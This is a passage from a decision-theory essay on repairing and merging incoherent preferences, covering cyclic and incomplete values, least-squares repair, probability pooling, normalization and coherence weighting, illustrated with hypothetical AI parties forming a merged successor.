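| z over x | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

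The original strengths add up to 7 around the circle. For any utility function they would add up to zero, since we would end at the score where we started. Least squares divides this 7 equally among the three pairs. Jiang and colleagues measure the loss by the *cyclicity ratio*, the cyclic part's share of the total squared strength. For Gamma this is (3 × 49/9) / (9 + 9 + 1) = 49/57, or about 86%. By the swaps index, the same preferences were 14% inconsistent.

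For comparison, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to exchange rates among seven currencies and found no cyclic part apart from rounding errors, so nobody could have profited by trading from one currency through others and back to the first.

Least squares and minimal reversal give Gamma the same ranking, but they can lead to different mergers. Suppose Alpha gets 2 units of utility from z and nothing from x or y, and the merging weights are equal. If Gamma contributes the scores 6, 3 and 0 from minimal reversal, the successor values x at 3, y at 1.5 and z at 1, and chooses x. Both parties had preferred z to x before the repair. If Gamma contributes its least-squares scores, with z set to zero, the successor values x at 0.67, y at 0.33 and z at 1, and chooses z, which is last in Gamma's repaired ranking. (A normalization rule that gave both of Gamma's functions the same range would remove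 this difference, because one is the other multiplied by 4.5.)

When all three strengths are equal, every score is zero and the cyclicity ratio is 100%. Gamma becomes indifferent among the three options, whether it had preferred each option to the next by 1 or by 1,000. An indifferent party has no influence on the successor. Minimal reversal would give Gamma some influence, but only by picking one of three tied rankings. Averaging those rankings would make the options equal again, since each option comes first, second and third once.

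Least squares can even reverse a preference that isn't part of any cycle. Suppose an agent prefers x to y by 1, y to z by 5, and x to z by 1. These preferences are transitive, so minimal reversal would leave them unchanged. But the least-squares scores are 2/3 for x, 4/3 for y and −2 for z, so y moves above x. Jiang and colleagues explain that their method requires strengths that add up, a stricter condition than transitivity. A utility function does need differences that add up, but scores of 6, 5 and 0 would meet that requirement without reversing any preference.

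This may not be a fault if the strengths are rough measurements of hidden scores. The agent's direct comparison suggests that x is better than y by 1. But y beats z by 5 and x beats z by only 1, which suggests that y is better than x by 4. It would be odd to ignore this indirect evidence. If the agent really does prefer x to y, though, there is nothing to estimate, and the repair has overridden that preference.

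With more options, the two methods' rankings can differ in any way, except that each method always ranks the other's top option above the other's bottom option. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin for this.

Least squares can show where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles. Almost all of them, though, prefer anything in the second list to anything in the first. A repair would have to invent an order within each list, but it would still rank the second list above the first. If all of a party's cycles were of this kind, it might lose very little in a merger.

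Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on Netflix users' ratings of six films. The cyclicity ratio was 0.77 with the average difference in stars, but 0.30 with only which film each viewer rated higher. The two measures ranked *Witness* and *October Sky* in opposite orders. In two triangles of films that included this pair, the cyclic part was 3.6 and 4.1 times as large as the gap between the pair's scores, so they advised against trusting the pair's order. The data came from many viewers, but a negotiator measuring one agent's preferences would face the same choice of measure.

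### Noise, or something the description left out

Whether any of these repairs is a good idea depends on why the agent has a cycle. If Gamma chose z over x because it misread the options, reversing that preference gives Gamma what it wanted. We would expect Gamma to avoid such a mistake when it chooses again with more care, or to want to correct it once someone points it out.

A cycle can also be a stable result of how an agent weighs its reasons. Jiang and colleagues note that even one person can have cyclic preferences if they use several criteria. Suppose Gamma judges futures by beauty, safety and freedom, and prefers whichever future is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the futures rank x, y, z for beauty; y, z, x for safety; and z, x, y for freedom. Gamma then prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and it has made no mistake in any comparison. These three orders are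 also the rankings that tie under minimal reversal, so a negotiator who breaks the tie in favour of x, y, z lets beauty decide everything. Least squares gives all three futures the same score, as if Gamma didn't care which it got, though Gamma has reasons for every choice.

Jiang and colleagues don't assume that the cyclic part is noise. When it is large, they see no reason to think that the consistent part is more informative about the data. On that view, there is no special reason to treat the 14% of Gamma's squared strength that remains after the repair as what Gamma really wants.

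Economists sometimes treat the effect of a starting point as a distortion. An earlier draft of the swaps paper, Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), takes this view of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more highly when they own it, and the swaps index removes it. That seems right for someone who overvalues a mug they were given a minute ago. But an agent might sincerely think it worse to destroy an old forest than to fail to plant a new one. Removing the effect of the starting point would remove that value too.

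Alternatively, we can keep the preferences and change how we describe the options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. We can remove this cycle without changing any of his preferences by dividing "home" into two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. His order from best to worst is then home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

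But if we can always do this, no preferences are ever contradictory. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) describes a moderate follower of David Hume, who thinks that no preference is irrational on its own but that some patterns of preferences are. This position is empty if we can excuse any pattern by dividing up the options. So we need a way to tell whether two descriptions refer to outcomes that differ for the agent. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), standard decision theory can't provide one, because it assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent. A negotiator would have to find out from Maurice, or from the structure of his values, whether cowardice matters to him.

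Redescription also complicates the merger, because each party's utility function would have to cover many more outcomes. If we labelled every option with the menu it came from, three options would become 12 outcomes, and ten would become 5,120.

Some of the new outcomes might have no place in the agent's ranking. Suppose the successor can choose any of Maurice's three holidays for him. Staying at home would now mean turning down both Rome and the mountains, and his three original preferences don't determine how good that is. It might be as cowardly as before, or the option of going to Rome might give him a respectable excuse. Removing the contradiction has left a gap in his preferences, which we need to fill before the merger can go ahead.

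### Values that matter only together

A negotiator might instead try to avoid choosing among Gamma's criteria by giving each one its own utility function and adding the functions together. In an online discussion, Wei Dai gave an example where this goes wrong even though no part of the agent's values is cyclic.

Suppose people want to be happy, but not by doing the same thing over and over again. A happy and varied future is worth 100 to them, a happy but boring one is worth 10, and an unhappy future is worth nothing, boring or not. Alice builds an AI that preserves only the value of happiness. Bob builds one that preserves only the dislike of boredom. The AIs then merge with equal weights:

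| Future | Original values | Merged values |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 100 | 100 |
| Happy but boring | 10 | 50 |
| Unhappy but varied | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy and boring | 0 | 0 |

The successor still ranks the best future first, but it is now far too willing to settle for half of it. Suppose it must choose between a certain future that is unhappy but varied and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of an unhappy and boring one. Under the original values, the gamble scores 40 and the certain future scores 0. The successor scores the certain future at 50 and the gamble at 40, so it chooses the certain future.

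Different merging weights wouldn't fix this. If happiness has a weight of w, the happy but boring future is worth 100w and the unhappy but varied one is worth 100(1 − w). These add up to 100 for any w, but in the original values they add up to 10. A sum of separate scores for happiness and variety can't represent that each is worth much more when the other is present.

Another participant in the discussion agreed that the merged function was "less than ideal", but thought that merging might often do better than this. In their example, a good future needs happiness, excitement, social interaction and meaning, and is worth nothing if any of them is missing. One AI has exactly these values. Each of four others leaves out a different requirement but still requires the remaining three. If all five merge with equal weights, the merged function assigns 100 to a future that meets all four requirements,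 20 to one that meets exactly three, and 0 to any other.

This is much closer to the original, because every AI still requires several things at once, while Alice's and Bob's AIs had each kept only one. But the successor would still choose a guaranteed future without happiness that met the other three requirements over a 15% chance of one that met all four.

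## Does it matter whether coherence comes before or after merging?

So far, someone has always filled Beta's gaps or broken Gamma's cycle before the merger. A negotiator could instead combine the parties' preferences first and make the result coherent afterwards. Whether the order matters is easier to work out for gaps than for contradictions. If the negotiator fills a gap the same way in both cases, the order makes no difference, because for any given t the successor adds the same function to Alpha's.

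The closest formal result concerns beliefs, not values. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) asks how to combine the probabilities of experts who contradict themselves and each other into one coherent set.

### Two experts whose probabilities don't add up

Amira and Benito are experts on influenza. Each gives one probability that the next pandemic will occur in 2019 and another that it won't. Amira's are 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito's are 0.2 and 0.6. Coherent probabilities would add up to 1, but Amira's add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8. To get a single coherent opinion from them, we have to both pool their probabilities and adjust them to add up to 1.

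Pettigrew considers two ways to pool experts' probabilities. Linear pooling takes their weighted average. Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of the expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

To fix an expert's probabilities c, we replace them with the nearest coherent probabilities c′. Pettigrew concentrates on two measures of distance:

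Squared Euclidean distance: Σ (c′(X) − c(X))²

Generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence: Σ [c′(X) · log(c′(X)/c(X)) − c′(X) + c(X)]

Each sum covers both possibilities, pandemic and no pandemic. Euclidean fixing adds the same amount to both of an expert's numbers, so Amira's become 0.7 and 0.3, and Benito's 0.3 and 0.7. Kullback-Leibler fixing multiplies both numbers by the same factor, which gives Amira 0.83 and 0.17, and Benito 0.25 and 0.75.

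Suppose Amira's weight is 0.4 and Benito's is 0.6. If we apply Euclidean fixing and then pool linearly, the probability of a pandemic is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. If we pool first, we get 0.32 for a pandemic and 0.40 against. These sum to 0.72, so we add 0.14 to each to bring the total to 1, and the probability of a pandemic is again 0.46.

The order matters with Kullback-Leibler fixing. Fixing first gives 0.4 × 0.83 + 0.6 × 0.25, or about 0.48. Pooling first gives 0.32/0.72, or about 0.44. The results differ because Benito's original numbers have a larger total than Amira's, so they count for more in the unfixed pool. Pooling first has the same effect as cutting Amira's weight from 0.4 to a third.

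We can calculate the other combinations in the same way:

| Pooling | Fixing | Fix first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Euclidean | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Kullback-Leibler | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Kullback-Leibler | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Euclidean | 0.458 | 0.496 |

Two operations commute if we can do them in either order and get the same result. Pettigrew proves that linear pooling commutes with Euclidean fixing, that geometric pooling commutes with Kullback-Leibler fixing, and that the other two pairs don't commute.

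Pettigrew first claimed that the linear and Euclidean pair commutes for any number of exclusive possibilities, but later corrected this. Suppose one expert gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, another gives them 0, 0 and 1, and the experts have equal weights. The third possibility ends up with a probability of 0.5 if we fix first and 0.4 if we pool first. The results differ because subtracting the same amount from each of the first expert's numbers to make them sum to 1 would make the last one negative, so the fix sets it to zero instead. Utilities can be negative, so this problem doesn't arise for values.

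Pettigrew also describes a method that pools the experts' probabilities and makes them coherent in one step. We choose the coherent probabilities with the smallest weighted average distance from the experts' original ones. With Euclidean distance, this again gives 0.46. With Kullback-Leibler divergence, the result depends on the direction of measurement. Measuring from the coherent probabilities to the experts' gives 0.496, the same as geometric pooling, and measuring in the other direction gives 0.444. So a single step removes the need to choose an order, but the result still depends on how we measure distance.

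Pettigrew calls the theorems "philosophical booster rockets" because they can extend an argument we already have, but can't establish on their own how to pool or how to fix. If we have a good argument for linear pooling, and we think the order of pooling and fixing shouldn't matter, the theorems give us an argument for Euclidean fixing too.

A possible reason to think the order shouldn't matter is that a similar dependence on order can cost a group money, as Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show in *Groupthink*. The board of an imaginary company averages its members' probabilities, and it gets a different result if the members learn a fact before averaging than if they learn it afterwards. A stockbroker exploits this by selling the board one bet before some news arrives and another afterwards. The bets cost $38,000 in total and pay back $37,000 whatever happens, though no member acting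 alone would have fallen for this.

This example depends on the group making decisions both before and after the news. A merger might make its parties coherent only once, so it needn't lose money this way. But if the order affects the result, the parties still need a reason to choose one order over the other.

Another response is to exclude anyone incoherent. A reader of *A dilemma for judgment aggregation*, a blog post about the same problem, suggested doing this with experts. The reply was that someone whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.41 is only slightly incoherent and probably still knows something useful. A simpler objection in a merger is that a party gets a share because it could otherwise fight, and it can fight even if its preferences are cyclic.

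### A preference that both parties share

Suppose party A ranks z first, x second and y third. Party B prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, all with equal strength. A and B agree that x is better than y and that z is better than x. They disagree only about y and z.

If B becomes coherent first, it can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. To see what happens next, we can give each party's first choice a utility of 2, its second choice 1 and its third choice 0, with equal merging weights:

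| B reverses | B's new ranking | Successor's ranking | Shared preference lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| z over x | x, y, z | x, z, y | z over x |
| x over y | y, z, x | z, y, x | x over y |
| y over z | z, x, y | z, x, y | None |

In the top two rows, the successor acts against a preference that both parties held before the repair. It would keep that preference if A's weight were above two thirds, since A would then outvote the repaired B. In the bottom row, the successor keeps both shared preferences, but only because B has become a copy of A.

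The negotiator could instead merge first and require the successor to keep every preference A and B share. The successor then prefers z to x and x to y, so by transitivity it must prefer z to y. The result is A's ranking again, and B loses its only disagreement with A even if B has 99% of the merging weight.

No other method can avoid this, because z, x, y is the only ranking that contains both shared preferences. B might still influence how strong the preferences are, such as how much better z is than x, and so affect which gambles the successor accepts. But neither order is neutral, because repairing B first could lose the shared preferences, while merging first can let A determine the whole ranking.

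### When the order makes no difference

The order doesn't matter if least squares is used to make the values coherent. Least squares calculates each option's score by adding and dividing the strengths of preference, and a merger takes a weighted average of those strengths, so either order gives the same scores. B's equal strengths cancel out, so if both agents have equal weight, the successor's scores are 0.5 for z, 0 for x and −0.5 for y.

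Decision analysts have studied this question for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people say how many times better one option is than another. If x is twice as good as y, and y is twice as good as z, then x should be four times as good as z, but people's answers are often inconsistent. One way to make them coherent is to take logarithms, which turns the ratios into differences, and then apply least squares. Csató (2017), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, reports that in 1987 Barzilai and colleagues singled out this logarithmic least squares method using the axiom that the result should be the same whether coherence comes before or after merging. Csató is reluctant to adopt that axiom straight away.

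With the eigenvector method, which is more popular in this field, the result can depend on whether we merge before or after calculating the weights. The method makes each option's weight proportional to the sum of its comparisons with all the options, each multiplied by the other option's weight. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) gives an example with two people and five options. For each person separately, option 1 comes first, with 23.06% of the weight to option 2's 22.43%. If we merge their comparisons before calculating the weights, option 2 comes first, with 23.12% to option 1's 22.69%. These margins are small, and Bozóki and Csató say the literature hasn't yet examined how likely such reversals are.

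Minimal reversal doesn't commute either, and here the effect can be large. Suppose A merges with Gamma, whose strengths are 3 for x over y, 3 for y over z and 1 for z over x. A's utilities are still 2 for z, 1 for x and 0 for y, so A and Gamma both prefer z to x by 1. With equal weights, the successor's ranking is:

| Method | Repair first | Merge first |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reversal | x, y, z | z, x, y |
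| Least squares | x, z, y | x, z, y |

If Gamma repairs itself by minimal reversal first, it again contributes 6 for x, 3 for y and 0 for z, and the successor chooses x. If the parties merge first, their average strengths are 2 for x over y, 0.5 for y over z and 1 for z over x. The weakest preference is now y over z, so the successor gives it up and chooses z.

A method that gives the same ranking in either order can still override a preference both parties share. Least squares, for example, puts x above z in both orders, although both prefer z. Merging first doesn't always protect shared preferences either. If A's weight falls below 0.4, z over x becomes the weakest preference in the merged cycle, and minimal reversal reverses it. A negotiator who wants to keep the shared preferences needs a separate rule that protects them.

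### Agreement about what?

The unanimity condition requires the successor to prefer one option to another whenever every party does. This can refer to the parties' preferences before or after repair, and the two can differ. For example, A and Gamma agree about z and x before Gamma's repair but not afterwards.

Csató's axiom, aggregation invariance, applies to the repaired rankings. If everyone's repaired ranking puts one option at least as high as another, the merged ranking must too, and it must put that option strictly higher if anyone's repaired ranking does. Least squares meets this condition, but it can still put x above z when it merges A's and Gamma's rankings, because Gamma's repaired ranking puts x above z.

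Merging first can break this kind of agreement. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, imagine three people who compare two options on three equally important criteria. The numbers show how many times better each person thinks the named option is:

| Criterion | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Option 2, by 2 | Option 2, by 2 | Option 1, by 99 |
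| Second | Option 2, by 2 | Option 1, by 99 | Option 2, by 2 |
| Third | Option 2, by 9 | Option 2, by 9 | Option 2, by 9 |

Each person prefers option 2 when they add up their own criteria. But if we first combine the three people's judgements on each criterion, using the geometric mean, the two extreme judgements have a large effect. Option 1 is then 2.91 times as good as option 2 on the first two criteria, and it wins overall by about 0.53 to 0.47.

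Persons 2 and 3 in this example each have conflicting criteria, though nobody has cyclic preferences. Everyone agrees on option 2 if these two resolve their own conflicts first, but the group loses that agreement if it combines the criteria before they do.

Forman and Peniwati think the right order depends on the kind of group. If its members give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation, they should pool their raw judgements. The group becomes a new "individual", and agreement among the members' separate conclusions no longer matters. If the members act in their own right and have different value systems, each should reach a conclusion before the group combines those conclusions.

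A value handshake has features of both. The parties give up their separate identities to create a new individual, but they bargain over its values while they are still rivals, and each needs to know whether the deal is good by its own standards. I think this makes the second case the better comparison. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI also lack a common purpose, and Brunelli (2019), in *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making*, notes that researchers have especially recommended pooling raw judgements for homogeneous groups that have one.

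Brunelli's main result also points to a practical drawback of merging first. When only two people merge their comparisons, each can work out the other's exact comparisons from the merged figures, their own figures and the weights. So if B merges before repairing its preferences, A can learn about B's cycle. If B repairs them in private first, it only has to reveal the resulting utility function.

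### Doing both at once

Computer scientists have a similar problem when they combine sets of beliefs that contradict one another. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) summarizes a framework by Konieczny and Pino Pérez called belief merging. The merged beliefs must satisfy a set of constraints while staying as close as possible to the whole collection of original beliefs. When all the beliefs and constraints are compatible, merging puts them together.

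*A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases* (2013) describes one version, which measures closeness by counting changes. For each state of affairs that the constraints allow, we count the basic facts we would have to change to satisfy each source. We then add up the counts and choose the state with the lowest total.

We can apply this to A and B by treating "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" as the basic facts. The constraint is that the result must be a ranking without ties.

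| Ranking | Changes to A | Changes to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x, y, z | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x, z, y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| z, y, x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y, x, z | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A's ranking wins. It would also win if we weighted the counts, as long as A had any weight, because every ranking requires at least one change to B.

Belief merging has a rule against favouring either of two sources that disagree, but B can't use it to argue that this is unfair. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's formal version, the rule covers only sources whose beliefs already satisfy the constraints, and A's do but B's don't.

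### Who should settle B's conflict?

The table also supports the best argument for merging first. Three rankings each differ from B's original preferences by one change. If B has no reason to prefer one of the three, it gives up nothing by accepting z, x, y. Either of the others would override two of A's preferences.

A more direct argument is that if the successor brings about x when it could have brought about z, both parties, as they were before the repair, would have wanted to change that choice.

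This second argument is weaker than it looks. B prefers y to z, x to y, and z to x, so it would have wanted to change any outcome, including z. A would have been satisfied with z, which is a reason to choose z for A's sake but not a reason to think it is best for both of them.

It also matters that A and B are merging values rather than estimates. Amira and Benito are estimating the same fact, so Amira's estimate can help correct a mistake in Benito's. But A's preference for z over x is no evidence of whether B has made a mistake about its own values. If B prefers z to x only because it misread the options, its agreement with A is a coincidence, and a rule that protects shared preferences would also protect the mistake.

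Suppose instead that B's cycle comes from judging futures by beauty, safety and freedom, as Gamma's did in an earlier example. The ranking by freedom is z, x, y, the same as A's. If the parties merge first and protect the preferences they share, the merger settles all of B's internal disagreements in favor of freedom, simply because that ranking happens to match A's. If B had thought it over first, it might have decided that beauty mattered most. It would then have ranked the futures x, y, z, and the parties would not have shared a preference for z over x.

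So B has a good claim to have its conflicts settled before the merger, but only if B settles them itself. If a negotiator finds three equally good repairs and picks one at random, nobody has consulted B's judgement. It is hard to see why that random choice should override a preference that A and B share.

The parties could therefore combine the two orders. B would first get a chance to resolve its cycle for its own reasons. If B still had no reason to prefer one of several repairs, the negotiator would pick the one that keeps the most preferences in common with A.

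## Does the procedure favour the party that is already coherent?

Even if B repairs its own cycle for its own reasons, it may have less influence on the merger than A, which had nothing to repair. The successor compares how strongly each party prefers one option to another, so anything that shrinks the measured strength of B's preferences helps A. This can happen during the repair or when the negotiator puts both parties on a common scale. The negotiator could also deliberately give an incoherent party a smaller merging weight.

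### Strength lost in the repair

Suppose B prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each by 1,000. A prefers z to x and x to y, each by 1. Least squares makes B indifferent among the three, as it did Gamma. The successor therefore adopts A's ranking, even if B has 99% of the merging weight.

Minimal reversal has the opposite effect. If B gives up its preference for z over x, it contributes 2,000 for x, 1,000 for y and 0 for z. Its preference for x over z is now twice as strong as any preference it had before the repair, and A has almost no influence. So a party with cyclic preferences can lose all its influence or gain more, depending on the method of repair.

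We could defend least squares by arguing that B has lost nothing. Whichever of the three options the successor picks, B likes one of the others more by 1,000 and one less by 1,000, so its preferences favour none of the three overall. Least squares also doesn't weaken B's preferences between these options and those outside the cycle. If B prefers each of the three to a fourth option, w, by 10, least squares gives x, y and z a score of 2.5 and w a score of −7.5, which preserves the difference of 10.

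But if B's cycle comes from conflicting reasons, such as beauty, safety and freedom, B may care a lot about which option it gets. A negotiator could respect this by counting each of B's pairwise preferences as a vote, without removing the cycle first. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies rules that can combine any sets of pairwise comparisons, including cyclic ones. Majority rule, for example, accepts a comparison if more than half of the agents do.

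Suppose a third party, C, ranks x first, y second and z third. All three parties prefer x to y, B and C prefer y to z, and A and B prefer z to x. B is on the winning side every time, so the majority's preferences form the same cycle as B's, and the successor has B's problem. Making every party coherent first wouldn't guarantee a coherent successor either. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which Endriss and Grandi generalize, concerns rules that respect unanimous preferences and decide each pair of options separately. With three or more options, such a rule can guarantee a full ranking only if one agent decides everything.

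### Why the midpoint weakens Beta

Beta has gaps and no cycle, but it can lose strength in a similar way. Under the midpoint completion, Beta's best future beats P by only 6, less than Alpha's margin of 7, so the successor chooses P. At either end of the range, Beta's best future beats P by 8.4.

Beta doesn't do worse in the merger just because it started with gaps. If it had always had a utility function with t = 0.5, it would have got P too. But the midpoint rule happens to select the version of Beta with the weakest preference for its favourite future. If we picked a coherent Beta by drawing t uniformly from its whole range, Beta's best future would beat P by 7.2 on average, and Beta would get that future about 58% of the time.

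When we average several utility functions, the gap between the best and worst options can't be larger than the average gap in the originals. Functions that disagree about which option is best partly cancel out. So any rule that completes a party's preferences by averaging the functions that fit them will tend to weaken that party if the other party's utilities stay the same.

Choosing the function with the largest gap would strengthen Beta instead. This rule would give t = 0.2 or t = 0.8, and the successor would choose R or Q. Beta's preferences don't support this rule any more than they support averaging.

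### Putting both parties on one scale

So far we have compared Alpha's 7 with Beta's 6 as if they were in the same units, but the comparison means nothing until someone chooses a normalization rule. With equal merging weights, three such rules give these results:

| Rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original numbers | P | Q |
| Give both parties the same range | P, Q and R tie | P and Q tie |
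| Give both parties the same variance | P, Q and R tie | Q |

Keeping the original numbers makes sense only if they already measure the same thing for both parties, such as how much each would pay from a shared budget.

To equalize the ranges, we set each party's worst future to 0 and its best to 1. Alpha's utilities become 1 for P and 0 for the others. If t is 0.8, Beta's become 0 for P, 1 for Q and about 0.43 for R. The successor then values P and Q at 0.5 each. P ties with Beta's favourite at every other t too, because Beta's favourite always gets 1 and P always gets 0. Completing Beta's preferences at the midpoint therefore no longer weakens Beta. The value of t still determines whether Q or R ties with P, and any extra merging weight for either party breaks the tie in that party's favour.

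This rule assumes that moving from the worst future to the best matters equally to both parties. If Alpha barely cares what happens and Beta cares enormously, the rule still gives them the same range.

The negotiator also has to decide which futures to include when setting the scale. Suppose Beta imagines an unachievable future with 20 forests and 20 cities. Beta would score it at 20 for every t, and Alpha would rate it at 4, the same as Q and R. If the negotiator includes it, Beta's score for Q at t = 0.8 falls from 1 to 0.42, while Alpha's scores stay the same. P then wins at every t, so including this future benefits Alpha.

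We could avoid imaginary futures by measuring what each party gains compared with fighting. Each party's expected result from a war would then score 0, and its best achievable future would score 1. This seems well suited to a value handshake, but it can be very sensitive to small differences in power. Suppose a war would destroy nothing, the winner would get its favourite future, and Alpha would have a 51% chance of winning. Alpha expects 7.57 from fighting, so its best future is a gain of 3.43, and its preference for P over Q becomes 7/3.43, or 2.04. At t = 0.8, Beta expects 4.116 from fighting and can gain 4.284, so its preference for Q over P becomes 8.4/4.284, or 1.96. The successor is therefore certain to choose P. Beta would have had a 49% chance of Q by fighting, so it should refuse to merge. The result is the same for every t, so neither Alpha's coherence nor Beta's gaps are responsible.

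Variance measures how far a party's utilities typically are from their average. Equalizing it assumes that every listed future is equally relevant and that each party's preferences should have the same overall spread across the list. At t = 0.5, Beta's scores of 0, 6 and 6 mirror Alpha's 11, 4 and 4 after rescaling, so all three futures tie. At t = 0.8, Beta's scores are 0, 8.4 and 3.6. The typical distance from the average (the standard deviation) is 3.30 for Alpha and 3.44 for Beta. Dividing by these gives Alpha a preference of 2.12 for P over Q and Beta a preference of 2.44 for Q over P, so Q wins.

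In this example, equalizing variance favours the party that started with gaps. Beta gets its best future at every t except 0.5. Alpha's utilities are all at one extreme or the other, while Beta also has an option in the middle. That option lowers Beta's variance relative to its range, so the rule stretches Beta's range more.

However, the result depends on how we divide up the futures. Suppose the negotiator lists three versions of Q that differ only in a detail neither party cares about. After normalization, Alpha's preference for P over Q is now 2.50 and Beta's for Q over P is 2.45, so P wins. This could easily happen if someone split outcomes more finely to remove a cycle, as we did with Maurice's holidays.

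With normalization, a difference of one part in a thousand in the strength of one preference can also determine whether a cyclic party has full influence or none. Suppose B prefers x to y and y to z, each with strength 1,000, and z to x with strength 999. Least squares gives x a score of 1/3, y a score of 0 and z a score of −1/3. Equalizing the ranges stretches these to 1, 0.5 and 0, so B has as much influence as any coherent party. If all three strengths are exactly 1,000, every score is zero, so there is no range to stretch and B has no influence.

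### Giving coherent parties more weight

A negotiator could also favour coherent parties openly by giving them more weight in the merger. Researchers who combine forecasts have tried giving more weight to people whose probabilities are more coherent, and this often makes the combined forecast more accurate.

The argument for it starts from a mathematical result about scoring rules, which penalize forecasts for being far from what happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) explains that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty whatever happens. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, and Amira gives a probability of 0.5 to a pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic. Her penalty is 0.26 if there is a pandemic and 1.06 if there isn't. Changing her probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the penalties to 0.18 and 0.98.

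This is a reason to fix Amira's forecast, but not to trust her less than Benito unless incoherence is also a sign that someone is a poor judge of the facts. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested this on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They weighted people by two measures of credibility, one based on incoherence and the other on distance from the consensus. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than unweighted ones. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people for extra, logically related probabilities and used them to adjust and weight each person's forecast. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

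Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), compare several formulas for the weights. They first replace each person's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, then give less weight to people whose probabilities had to move further. Amira's had to move a distance of 0.28 and Benito's 0.14. Three formulas, in their mildest versions, give these results:

| Weight | Amira's share | Benito's share | Probability of a pandemic |
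|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Falls exponentially with distance | 46% | 54% | 0.49 |
| One divided by rank | 33% | 67% | 0.43 |
| Lead over the least coherent person | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |

The last formula always gives the least coherent person a weight of zero. This hardly matters in a large group, but in a merger of two parties, a tiny contradiction would leave one party with no weight and the other with all of it. Gamma would be penalised this way, but Beta would not, because Beta has gaps but no contradictions.

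Collins and colleagues reanalysed two sets of experiments to find out why weighting by coherence works. In one set, 58 students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. Someone who knows the answer gives coherent probabilities without trying, because the truth is coherent. Weighting worked better when the related questions were far apart, which made it hard for anyone who didn't know the answer to stay coherent. A student's coherence on a topic predicted their accuracy on it much better than their coherence on other topics did.

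In the other set, 2,858 people used statistics about two species of turtle to work out missing probabilities. The error fell by up to 38.0%, but the task was to apply Bayes' theorem to the figures provided, so being coherent was much the same as being right.

Four people in the turtle experiments answered 0.50 to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 0.25 on average, and the formulas gave these people a high weight. Collins and colleagues warn that people who are confident in a wrong answer can also be coherent, and that the weights can't distinguish them from real experts.

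These reasons don't seem to apply to values, because the parties to a merger, unlike the forecasters, aren't estimating the same facts. A paperclip maximizer can be perfectly coherent without being a better guide to what a forest lover wants. The reasons might apply if both parties were trying to find out what is objectively good. Even then, the paperclip maximizer could be coherent but wrong, like the confident person who has the wrong answer.

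A negotiator might reply that an agent's stated values can record its real ones with some error. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* interprets incoherent forecasts in this way. If the forecasts were coherent before random noise was added, the most likely originals are the coherent forecasts that require the smallest squared change. Perhaps Gamma's cycle also comes from noise, and we should give Gamma less weight because we know less about what it wants.

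But uncertainty about Gamma's utility function doesn't by itself justify a smaller merging weight. To maximize the expected value of the weighted sum, the successor should average Gamma's possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and leave the merging weight unchanged. If those functions disagree, averaging already weakens Gamma's preferences, so reducing the merging weight as well would penalize Gamma twice for the same uncertainty.

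### Voters who don't rank every candidate

Elections provide another test of whether incomplete preferences put a voter at a disadvantage. Under the Borda rule, a voter who ranks four candidates gives 3 points to the first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Many voters rank only their favourites, so someone has to decide how many points to give the candidates they leave unranked.

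Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, compare three ways to score candidates that a voter leaves unranked. The pessimistic rule treats each of them as last, the optimistic rule treats each as coming immediately after the ranked candidates, and the averaged rule takes the midpoint. Under another version, the modified Borda count, voters who rank fewer candidates have fewer points to give. A voter who ranks only one candidate gives it 1 point, while a voter who ranks four gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 (Electowiki, *Borda count*).

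Suppose one voter ranks w, x, y and z in that order, and another votes only for y:

| Rule | Second voter's points for y | Points for each other candidate | Winner |
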